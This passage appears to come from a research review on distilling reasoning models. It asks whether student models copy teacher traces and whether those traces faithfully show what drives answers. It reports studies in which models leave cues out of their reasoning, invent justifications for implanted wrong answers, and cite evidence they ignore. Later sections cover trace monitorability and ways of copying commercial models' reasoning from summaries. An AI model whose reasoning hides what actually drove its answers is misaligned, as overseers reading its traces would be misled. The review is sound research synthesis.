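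In two students with 7B and 8B parameters, correct responses contained a higher proportion of teacher sentences than incorrect ones. Boosted sentences, in which training amplified the student's own habits, were more common in the incorrect responses. In a third model, LIMO-v2, which was trained on only 800 examples, boosted sentences were instead more common in the later parts of correct responses. Amplifying a student's habits seems to help only if those habits were good.

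These are correlations, and an easier problem might lead to both more teacher-like text and a right answer. But Liu and colleagues also ran a training experiment, using datasets with several teacher responses to each question. Training on the response with the most teacher sentences gave average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than choosing a response at random, in four combinations of teacher and student.

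Responses with many teacher sentences also tend to be long. In the combination with the largest gain, choosing responses at random gave an average of 56.2%, choosing the longest gave 57.9%, and choosing by the number of teacher sentences gave 58.7%, so length alone could account for about two thirds of the improvement. The method also can't separate a teacher's way of solving problems from its way of talking, because "Wait, let me check" counts as a teacher sentence if the original student would rarely have written it.

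A student's attention patterns give some evidence of how it uses the sentences in its reasoning trace. When a model processes a token, its attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often ones that set a plan or express doubt. Interpretability researchers had earlier called such sentences *thought anchors* because they have an unusually large influence on the rest of the trace.

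In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student comes to focus on the same sentences as its teacher. The teacher was a 7B Qwen model that was itself a student of R1, and the new student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both models read 128 of the teacher's traces, and the researchers ranked the sentences in each trace by how much attention each one received from these attention heads.

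| Agreement with the teacher | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, MATH | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Overlap of top five sentences, MATH | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Rank correlation, MMLU | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of top five sentences, MMLU | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of sentences in both top fives divided by the number in at least one. A rise from 0.33 to 0.41 means the two lists share about 2.9 sentences instead of about 2.5. Most of the agreement was there before the student was trained on any traces, though Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits its teacher's anchors. Some sentences probably matter whichever model reads the text.

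The increase is still evidence against pure surface imitation, since copying phrases wouldn't obviously require attending to the same places. The evidence would be stronger with a control student trained on another model's traces, because practice at reading any long traces might have the same effect. The test also used traces the teacher had written, so it doesn't show what the student attends to in its own.

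### Does checking repair errors?

The self-correction test has the clearest result of the four. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, four distilled and four trained with reinforcement learning, on five mathematics benchmarks. They had another model mark every place where a trace reached a possible final answer, and treated the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of 426 marked answers.

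Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and those that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure somewhat understates how well the models correct wrong answers, because a check can't repair an answer that is already right. A better measure is how often the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong. For the students Kang and colleagues trained themselves, this rate was about 4% to 6%.

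They trained those students to find out what reflections in the training data contribute. They took correct traces with more than six candidate answers and made six datasets by cutting the traces off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The teacher then finished each trace. Each dataset contained 28 million tokens, so the ones with more reflections covered fewer problems. Across two students, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training on traces with six candidate answers gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

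Next they varied how many of the training traces contained a successful correction, from none to all. Students trained on traces that all contained a correction were no better at fixing their own wrong answers than students trained only on traces whose candidate answers were all correct. Imitation apparently taught the students to write reflections and to solve more problems at the first attempt, but not to find their mistakes.

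The models trained with reinforcement learning behaved in much the same way. In two models compared before and after that training, first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflections rose by only 0.3 and 0.1. The imagined student that writes an idle "wait, let me check" may therefore be copying its teacher fairly accurately, rather than failing to learn what the teacher does.

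This analysis misses some useful self-correction. If a model corrects a mistake in its working before reaching any answer, the analysis counts the response as right first time. Students may have learned to do this from traces full of reflections, which would explain why their first answers improved. However, those first answers took no more tokens than before, so the students weren't doing much extra checking before they answered.

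The checks a model makes after its first candidate answer are somewhat useful. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer saved 29.9% of its tokens but lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

### Text as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for how a student can depend on its trace even though so much of the trace does nothing that the words describe. The paper suggests that people misunderstand what the text is for. It treats the text as stored state, the information a process needs to continue, rather than as an explanation of what the process has done.

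Their argument starts from how a model generates text. Each token comes from a limited amount of computation, and only the text carries anything new into the next round. (Models do keep internal results from earlier tokens, but only to save time, as they could recompute them from the text.) If *S*ₖ is the text after *k* rounds and *M* is the model, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. The model can solve problems that need more than one round of computation because it can leave itself intermediate results.

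They compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would need the notes to continue, but the notes would leave out the mental arithmetic done between them and might be in a private shorthand that an observer would misread.

A program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, shows both possibilities. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and the program needs the first five numbers to work out the sixth:

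$$1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1 = 42$$

The list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 is necessary for getting 42 but doesn't show this calculation. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its notes would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and would work just as well, but anyone who took them literally would get every number wrong.

On this account, a student can pass the dependence test even if "I need to reconsider" doesn't mean that it is reconsidering. But the account shows only that a model *could* use words in a private way, and distillation gives some reason to think that models usually don't. If R1's traces were largely in a code that only R1 could read, they should have taught Qwen and Llama models little, but those models improved a great deal. Students also lost most of their gains when researchers put the steps in the wrong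 order. The first possibility, that traces leave out most of the computation, is much harder to dismiss.

### One path through a branching search

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) offer another account in *RLKD*, based on what a trace omits. They divide each step of reasoning into choosing a sub-problem and solving it. At a given point, a teacher might factor an equation with probability 0.5, substitute a new variable with probability 0.3, or draw a graph with probability 0.2, but the trace shows only the option the teacher took. A student that imitates the trace therefore learns to follow one path without learning how to choose between paths.

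Xu and colleagues instead let the student write its own solutions and use reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the same sub-problems as the teacher. A separate model breaks both traces into steps. The student earns a point for each step where its choice matches the teacher's. The point is halved if the stated sub-problem differs, and halved again if its answer differs. Scoring stops at the first choice that doesn't match. They combine this with a reward for correct answers, and report that a Qwen2.5-Math student trained on 0.1% of the data did better than one trained the standard way, by imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

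The experiment supports their method more than their explanation of why imitation falls short. Like the imitation loss, their reward compares the student with one written path, so it contains no more information about the options the teacher rejected. The imitation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so it doesn't inherently favour a single path. After enough traces from similar problems, the student should learn to factor about half the time and substitute about a third of the time. But it can't easily learn from a few traces which features of a problem make one option better.

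Traces from reasoning models also include some of the branches that failed. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses an idealised search task in which ordinary imitation produces a model whose computation at answer time grows exponentially. The paper proves that imitating traces from a model already trained with reinforcement learning avoids this, and attributes the improvement to the backtracking in those traces. So imitation can in principle pass on an efficient search, but the proof doesn't guarantee that real students learn one. The students that saw thousands of successful corrections didn't get better at correcting themselves, which suggests that real students often don't.

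### Moving the computation out of the text

If a trace is stored state, a model that could do the same computation internally wouldn't need to write it. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to do the computation internally. Their coauthor Kambhampati had argued against calling these traces reasoning.

The teacher and the student are copies of one model. The teacher first solves a problem with a trace, and the researchers keep only correct solutions. They then give the teacher the problem and the first part of its trace, and give the student just the problem. From there the training is on-policy distillation, with the loss

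$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, z_{\le k}, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the student's response and *z* up to *k* is the part of the trace that only the teacher receives. *D*_KL measures how far the student's probabilities π_S are from the teacher's π_T, and 𝔼 averages over problems and responses. To match a teacher that already has half the working, the student has to behave as if it had done that half itself.

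The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and on graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The table gives approximate results for Qwen3-4B when the researchers hid the whole trace from the student.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tokens | Graph colouring accuracy (%) | Tokens |
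|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no trace | 86 | 260 | 29 | 1,500 |
| Untrained, with trace | 94 | 2,300 | 92 | 6,000 |
| Trained, whole trace hidden | 92 | 290 | 12 | 70 |

On GSM8K the student recovered most of the benefit of a trace with about an eighth of the text. This doesn't show that the computation moved entirely into the model's weights, because the student still wrote about 290 tokens, which is enough for a short worked solution and slightly more than the untrained model wrote without a trace. On graph colouring it wrote about 70 tokens, which leaves room for little more than the list of colours, and it did worse than before training.

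Hiding only part of the trace worked much better. With 70% hidden, the student scored 97.5% on graph colouring, above the teacher, and used a little over half as many tokens. Kalwar and colleagues note that such students' traces seem disconnected, as if they began partway through the reasoning. So a trace can become harder to follow while the model gets better at the task.

They infer that a model can't fully internalise graph colouring, but their comparison with plain imitation complicates this. The same 4B model, trained by imitation on finished colourings alone, wrote only 68 tokens and scored 88.7% on new graphs of the kind it had trained on, so it could find most of those colourings without writing any steps. On harder graphs that needed six colours, its score fell to 11.4%. On GSM8K it solved nothing and wrote until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens. Leaving half of each trace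 in the training text raised the score on the harder graphs to 60.2%.

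## Does a student's trace show what drives its answers?

A student can depend on the text it writes even if that text misdescribes how it reaches its answers. Anyone who reads a trace to find out why a model did something needs the description to be right. There is a simple argument that imitation puts this at risk:

1. A teacher's trace may report what drove the teacher's answer.
2. The imitation loss pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's text, whatever drives the student's own answers.
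3. So the student's trace may describe causes that the student doesn't have.

If a teacher model often defers to experts and writes that it is doing so, a student trained on its traces learns to write "I'll go with the professor" in similar places. The student might then write this even when it has memorized the answer and would have given it anyway. The opposite error, leaving out something that did influence the answer, is more worrying. A student may have biases that its teacher lacks, such as favoring whichever option comes first. The teacher's traces never mention that bias, so the student has no examples of reporting it.

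The opposing argument is that a small model can't solve a hard problem in one step, so it has to work through the text. If it works through the same steps as its teacher, the same causes may drive its answers. When it writes "carry the 1" and then computes the next digit from that 1, the sentence describes the student's computation as accurately as it described the teacher's.

That reply works well for calculations, but it applies much less to influences on the steps themselves, such as a hint that determines which option the student argues for. Both arguments could be right about different parts of the same trace.

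### Does the trace mention a hint that changed the answer?

One way to test faithfulness is to add something to a question that may influence the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (January 2025) asked models multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, with and without a cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If a model switched its answer to D when the cue was added, the cue had probably caused the switch, because cues typically switched 10% to 30% of a reasoning model's answers, while models changed their answers for unrelated reasons only about 1% to 5% of the time. A second model then judged whether each switched response described the cue as a factor in the answer. Just repeating the cue didn't count.

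DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but doesn't write long traces. R1's rate depended heavily on the cue. It acknowledged a long argument for one option 34% of the time, a black square that had marked the right answers in example questions 25% of the time, and a wrong answer inserted as its own earlier reply only 6% of the time. When the user objected and asked "Are you sure?", the models rarely or never acknowledged the influence. So the first step of the argument above is only partly true of R1, because its traces often leave out what changed its answer.

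Chua and Evans suspected that ordinary chat models do worse because their training rewards responses that people like to read. When they used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a reward, it scored responses higher if they didn't mention the cue. R1's main reward did not depend on the content of the trace. Imitation doesn't apply either reward directly, but the student copies text shaped by one of them.

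*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) later tested a larger set of 12 open-weight reasoning models, giving them six kinds of hint on 498 questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. But all 12 models were trained with some reinforcement learning, and Young doesn't list any of them as distilled, so the study can't show how students compare.

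Rates from different studies aren't comparable either. Young cites an earlier test in which R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, compared with the 59% for the professor cue, but the hints and the judging both differed. When Young applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 responses, the highest overall rate was 12.9 percentage points above the lowest.

Young also cites a finding that, on logic puzzles, R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A student trained on R1's traces could pick up this habit, in which case it would look honest when someone tried to mislead it but would rarely mention helpful hints.

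*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* ran the cue test on students, three of them distilled from R1. Besides the professor's opinion, it used a hint hidden in what looked like metadata. Where a hint had changed the answer, the researchers measured the probability of the hinted answer after each step of the trace. They expected a trace that left out the hint to be a justification written after the fact, with that probability high from the start.

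In the 7B and 8B students, the probability often rose during the trace instead, even when the trace never mentioned the hint. In the two models trained with reinforcement learning, the probability was high and fairly steady from the start, including when the trace credited the hint.

A student might, for example, read that the professor favours B, write down three facts that support B, and become more confident with each one. The facts do move the student toward its answer, but the trace leaves out why the student looked for them. This is the clearest evidence that a student can learn to depend on its trace without learning to make the trace faithful, and it considerably weakens the reply to the central argument.

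### Planting the answer in the model's memory

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted a cause that, unlike a hint in the prompt, readers of the trace couldn't see. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly and fine-tuned it to associate each one with a particular wrong answer. Then they let it reason as usual. If it still gave the implanted answer, they knew the answer had come from the fine-tuning, whatever reasoning appeared in the trace.

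Sometimes the model gave reasoning that led to the implanted answer. Five students of R1 did this significantly more often than models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, which Wang and colleagues class as trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that distilled students tend to retrieve an answer from memory and invent reasons for it.

The experiment does show that students can write convincing reasons that had nothing to do with the answer. The comparison with other models is weaker, because of how the researchers counted. Their rate is the share of all questions on which the model both gave the implanted answer and wrote a trace supporting it:

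$$P(\text{implanted and supported}) = P(\text{implanted}) \times P(\text{supported} \mid \text{implanted})$$

Suppose one model gives the implanted answer on 40% of questions and another on 20%, and each writes a trace supporting that answer half of the time it gives it. The first model then writes supporting traces on 20% of all questions and the second on 10%, although both are equally likely to invent reasons for the implanted answer when they give it. R1's students gave the implanted answer more often than the comparison group, so some of the difference in rates must come from that. The comparison group also includes Qwen3-8B, which other researchers class as a distilled model.

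In a second test, Wang and colleagues left the model's memory unchanged and added a sentence to the end of its trace, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is B". R1's students switched to the suggested answer more often than the other models did. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the students have low confidence in their own reasoning, but heavy dependence on whatever the trace contains could also explain it. The students were more easily swayed by both their memory and their trace, so one influence does not rule out the other. Larger models resisted both, and all models resisted better on mathematics and logic than on other subjects.

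### What happens when someone removes a step?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, looked for dependence on individual steps. They split a model's reasoning into sentences, removed one, and asked for the answer again with the question and the remaining sentences in the prompt. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also gave the model one sentence at a time with the question. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that are enough to bring back the original answer. Their overall score is

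$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

which is high when most steps matter and no single step is enough. The table gives percentages for judging whether film reviews are positive or negative and for grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |
| "DeepSeek-R1-32B" | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
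| "DeepSeek-R1-70B" | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes models use their steps, and cite o4-mini and two R1 models as independent confirmation. But the paper lists the two R1 models as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which are smaller students of the 671-billion-parameter R1. DeepSeek trained these students by imitation alone, without reinforcement learning of their own.

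If the figures are right, then imitating a teacher's traces is enough to make a model depend on its steps, as the reply to the central argument predicts. The study didn't test R1, so it can't show whether the students depend on their steps as much as their teacher does. It also didn't test the Qwen and Llama models the students started from, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is a poor substitute because it differs from the students in size, design and training data.

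However, the figures look doubtful. In the sufficiency test on reviews, the prompt contains the whole review and the one sentence of reasoning. There are only two possible labels, so random guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Both R1 students also fell below half. The 32B student can solve over 70% of the problems on AIME 2024, but when it was given a complete maths problem and one step of a solution, it reproduced its earlier answer only 5.7% of the time.

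The most likely explanation is that many responses contained no answer the scoring program could read, perhaps because these models were still writing a new trace when they ran out of tokens. If the program counted those responses as changed answers, it would raise the necessity scores and lower the sufficiency scores of the models that write long traces. A simple control would settle the matter by giving each model its complete trace back and counting how often its answer "changes". The protocol consists of removing, isolating and shuffling sentences, so it doesn't include that control. Until someone adds it, the 40% and 91% are weak evidence about either reinforcement learning or imitation.

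A low necessity score is hard to interpret even when the scoring works, because a later sentence often repeats the result of an earlier one. For example, removing "6 and 9 make 15" does little harm to the answer if the next line is "write the 5 and carry the 1".

### Right answers from wrong steps

A student's trace can be invalid even when its answer is right. Part of the word-problem study by Puduppully and colleagues used a small model trained only on correct traces and a program that could check every step. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, 0.5% of the model's correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and to 31.6% (750 of 2,376 correct answers) with 23.

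Just over half of those 750 traces had the right format and no arithmetic mistakes. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in a step. In one of the paper's problems, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that uses the number of manatees per marsh where it should use the number of glands per manatee gets the same total, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic won't notice the error.

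Such a trace can still be faithful, since the model may have used the wrong quantity and still reached the right answer. The model also had no teacher, because a program wrote its training traces. But the finding limits what someone can learn about a student by checking familiar problems. The traces became less reliable on longer problems, even though nothing in the training encouraged the model to hide anything.

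Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems compute only the quantities the question needs, and took this as a sign of planning. But the training traces also computed only those quantities. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a second model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On 15-operation problems, only 40.2% of its traces were free of unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the first model. Since 37.8% of those problems had no unneeded quantities, the second model hardly ever left out unneeded steps when there were any to compute.

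They also asked the first model about a different quantity in the same problem text. Among its correct answers on 20-operation problems, the share with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra steps led toward the quantity the original question asked for. The paper says minimality fails in this test, which seems too strong because over 90% of the correct answers still had no unneeded steps. But the model's avoidance of unneeded steps, which had looked like planning, came largely from the training text.

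### Answers that survive a change in the evidence

When a model answers questions about a document, its trace usually points to passages in the document. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer depends on those passages. They used questions about scientific papers and edited the fact in each paper that determined the answer, along with any later mentions of it, so that the paper supported a different answer. They call it *evidence bypass* when a model answers correctly from the original paper and then gives the same answer for the edited one.

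The student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher was a 30B Qwen model. The table gives percentages for QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing. The last column is the share of relevant claims in the response that the document supports.

| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Bypass | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
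| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's traces, plain imitation | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |

The methods that raised accuracy most also raised bypass most. On-policy distillation improved accuracy slightly, but it also increased the share of questions on which the student kept an outdated answer from roughly 10% to about 19%.

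The increase was largest on questions where the student already strongly preferred one answer. Before training, Xu and colleagues asked the student the questions without any document and sorted the questions by how strongly it preferred the original answer. On-policy distillation added about 5 points of bypass in the quarter with the weakest preferences and 20 points in the quarter with the strongest. Training seems to have made the student more likely to give answers it already preferred, while it still wrote as if it had found them in the document.

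This measures behaviour, and Xu and colleagues do not present it as a direct view of the model's reasoning. The study also gives no bypass rate for the teacher, so the table fits two explanations. The 30B teacher may remember more about published papers than the 4B student and may ignore edits too, in which case the student would have learned the habit from it. Or the teacher may rarely ignore edits, in which case the student learned to sound as if it reads the evidence but did not learn to use it.

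The problem seems fixable. When the researchers marked the crucial passage for the teacher but not the student, bypass fell to 14.8% and accuracy rose to 60.6%. This requires someone to have already found the passage. A more practical method trains the student on both versions of each document and penalises it unless it prefers the right answer for each version. This lowered bypass to 25.9% and kept most of the accuracy gain, at 51.9%.

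### Traces written by someone who knew the answer

The central argument depends on the student having a faithful account of the teacher's reasoning to copy. A rationalised trace isn't one, because the teacher had the answer before writing it. Developers often produce these traces when a teacher fails a problem, by showing it the solution and asking for reasoning that leads to it.

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 maths problems, once without the answer (ordinary traces) and once with the answer and a request to reach it (rationalised traces). They kept only traces that ended correctly and trained a fresh copy of the same model on each set. The copy trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as before training, while the copy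 trained on rationalised traces scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively. Cutting the ordinary traces to the length of the rationalised ones made almost no difference, so length wasn't the cause.

Most of the harm came from the instruction. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. So a developer who has to show the answer can avoid much of the harm by changing the instruction.

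The student trained on rationalised traces also picked up their habit of mentioning the final answer early. Lee and colleagues counted how often a trace mentions its final answer in the first fifth of the text. In the training data, 47.4% of the rationalised traces did so, compared with 26.6% of the ordinary ones. On new problems, with no answer supplied, the student trained on rationalised traces did so 48.7% of the time, and the student trained on ordinary traces 36.5%. Some of these mentions must be coincidence, because a small number like 2 can easily appear early for other reasons, and even the untrained model had a rate of 38.7%. The difference between the students persists on problems they both solved, which suggests that the first had learned to write as if the answer were already known.

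Lee and colleagues measured accuracy and the position of the answer, not faithfulness. Still, the loss of accuracy suggests that the student's answers depended at least partly on its trace. If they had not, worse traces should have done little harm. But the student with worse traces failed to produce any answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, against 0.4% for the other student, and it made more mistakes when it did finish.

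The harm doesn't extend to every kind of task. Lee and colleagues found none on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science, and Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, found a benefit on questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. Before training, their student, also Qwen3-8B, answered 34.2% of the questions in the MuSiQue benchmark exactly right. Training on its own successful traces raised this to 42.6%, and a recipe that also used rationalised traces raised it to 51.0%. In Li and colleagues' own method, a second model revises the student's drafts and uses the answer to repair the failed ones. This method reached 58.4%, compared with 56.2% for training on answers alone, and did much better than answer-only training on a benchmark the student hadn't trained on.

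In these questions the evidence is in the prompt, so a writer who knows the answer can point to the passages the student needs to learn to find. In a maths problem, knowing the answer lets the writer skip the search that the student will have to do by itself. Neither study tested whether the better-scoring students gave true accounts of how they reached their answers.

Reconstructed traces pose the same problem, and a further one because a model other than the teacher wrote them. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains a generator to rebuild traces from visible responses. It tests the generator partly on Xiaomi's MiMo, an open model whose real traces are available for comparison. The paper notes that a more accurate student doesn't prove that the generator recovered the original reasoning. A student trained on the rebuilt traces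 could at best learn the generator's account of how the teacher might have reasoned.

### Who has compared a student with its own teacher?

Few studies have tested whether students' traces are as faithful as their teachers', and the direct comparisons measure something else. Hu and colleagues compared how well trace length tracked human effort in R1 and its six students. Hartman and colleagues compared which sentences a teacher and its student attend to, and Liu and colleagues calculated the probability a teacher assigns to its student's sentences.

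None of these faithfulness studies compared a teacher with its student. Chua and Evans tested R1 but none of its students, while *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Wang and colleagues, and Basu and Chakraborty tested R1's students but not R1 itself. Xu and colleagues compared a student with an earlier version of the same model. The results for R1 can't be combined with those for its students, because the studies used different hints, questions and judges.

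The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, since R1, its students and the models they started from all have open weights. Researchers could give the same hinted questions to R1, a student and the model that student started from, and have the same judge read all the responses. If the student acknowledged hints more often than its starting model, imitation would have passed on some of R1's tendency to acknowledge them. A rate below R1's would mean that some of that tendency had been lost. The most informative version would use a hint that changes the student's answers but not R1's. R1's traces would contain no examples of reporting that influence, so a student that reported it would be doing more than copying.

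### What later training does to a student's trace

Developers often fine-tune a student again for a particular job, using examples without traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* did this with four reasoning models and a set of chemistry questions. By the end of training, one of the models, R1's 8B Llama student, had stopped writing complete traces on chemistry questions and wrote them on only 58% of grade-school maths problems.

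The result depended on a formatting choice. When the training examples contained an empty reasoning block instead of no block, the same student kept writing traces on 71% of chemistry questions and on all the maths problems. But Qwen3-8B did better on maths without the block, so developers have to test each model. Excluding the empty block from the loss also helped the Llama student, which then kept its traces on 62% of chemistry questions. Adding new traces from GPT-5 mini helped that student keep nearly all of its traces but worked badly for Olmo-3-7B, another of the four models.

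Accuracy alone may not show that a student has stopped writing traces. Three of the four models kept improving at chemistry after their traces had disappeared. On the maths problems, Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy fell to 80%, but it still got 98% right when it wrote a trace. Anyone who relies on a student's traces therefore has to check that the student still writes them before asking whether they are faithful.

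It is unclear whether reinforcement learning after distillation makes traces more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked Qwen3-4B and a 1.5B model, apparently R1's smallest student, through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions, improved within about the first 300 training steps. But Basu and Chakraborty cite a study by Han and colleagues in which the same kind of training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. The measures differ, so both results could be right.

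Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports that limiting how much information can bypass the trace during training made models' shortcuts more visible in their reasoning and, in some settings, made them less likely to follow wrong hints. Training text can also reduce faithfulness, since documents about monitoring AI models can change what a model discloses in its trace.

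## Can reasoning be shown without becoming useful training data?

A student model can imitate only the text its developer can obtain, so a company that wants to prevent imitation can limit what it releases. It can publish a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw trace, publish only the answers, or alter the trace so that people can follow it but student models learn little from it. Researchers have tested all three by training students on the resulting text, and the students usually learn more than the company would want.

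### How much does a summary give away?

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) measured what a student loses when its training traces are much shorter. Two open teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each supplied about 283,000 traces with correct answers. Two other models then rewrote every trace, with instructions to keep the essential steps. The rewritten traces averaged between 8.6% and 21% of the original length, depending on the teacher and the rewriting model. The researchers trained four students, with 0.8B to 20B parameters, on the different versions.

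The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the students, trained with LoRA on the Qwen teacher's output.

| Student | Raw traces | Compressed by Llama 70B | Compressed by Ministral 14B | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Raw traces produced the best student in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. Students trained on compressed traces reached 89% to 96% of the raw-trace accuracy, but those figures understate the loss, because students trained on answers alone already reach most of that accuracy. Raw traces raised the 9B student's score 8.1 points above training on answers alone. The milder compression kept about 60% of that gain, and the harsher one kept about 40%. The smallest student kept about 80% of its gain with either compression.

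In return, compression made the students much cheaper to train and run. The compressed training sets had 12% to 30% as many tokens as the originals, training ran 2 to 7.6 times faster, and the trained students wrote 3 to 19 times less text per question. Someone copying a model on a small budget might well choose the compressed version.

These results come mostly from questions that don't need much working. Nearly 60% of the training pool came from a single collection of medical exam questions, and most test questions were multiple choice. Compression could lower students' performance more on competition mathematics, where they seem to depend more on long traces.

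Griot and colleagues also compared training on summaries with training on raw traces cut off at the same length. Summaries were clearly better for the Llama student, but for the 9B and 20B students, the cut-off traces did about as well as the more heavily compressed summaries. The cut-off traces were easier to predict, so they gave a lower training loss in every case, but they usually led to lower accuracy.

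Summaries from commercial models can teach a weak student too. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on output from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose providers limit how much of the reasoning they show. The student solved 52% to 55% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 3% after training on questions and answers alone. The untrained model scored under 1%, probably because it didn't put its answers in the expected form, so part of the gain must come from learning that form. On the harder MATH benchmark, the student scored 12% to 16% after training on the commercial output and 11% after training on questions and answers alone.

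A student model that starts out stronger can get worse after fine-tuning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries lowered its MATH-500 score from 71.2% to 56.8%, or to 58.0% when it was trained on the answers alone.

These summaries seem to have been so much less useful than the ones in *Compress-Distill* because of their content, not their length. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 mini's summaries were about a fifth as long as its hidden traces, which matches the mildest compression that Griot and colleagues used. But the example summary that Zhang and colleagues print gives a plan (compute two vectors, set up a proportion, solve it) without any of the results. A student model can't learn much from that, and a reader can't check it. A summary with enough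 working for a reader to check would probably be decent training data.

### Exact traces or what the customer sees?

For a provider, the most important comparison is between its raw traces and everything it already shows customers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes an internal study that made this comparison. OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The baseline copy learned from final responses, tool interactions and reasoning summaries, while another copy learned from the teacher's exact traces.

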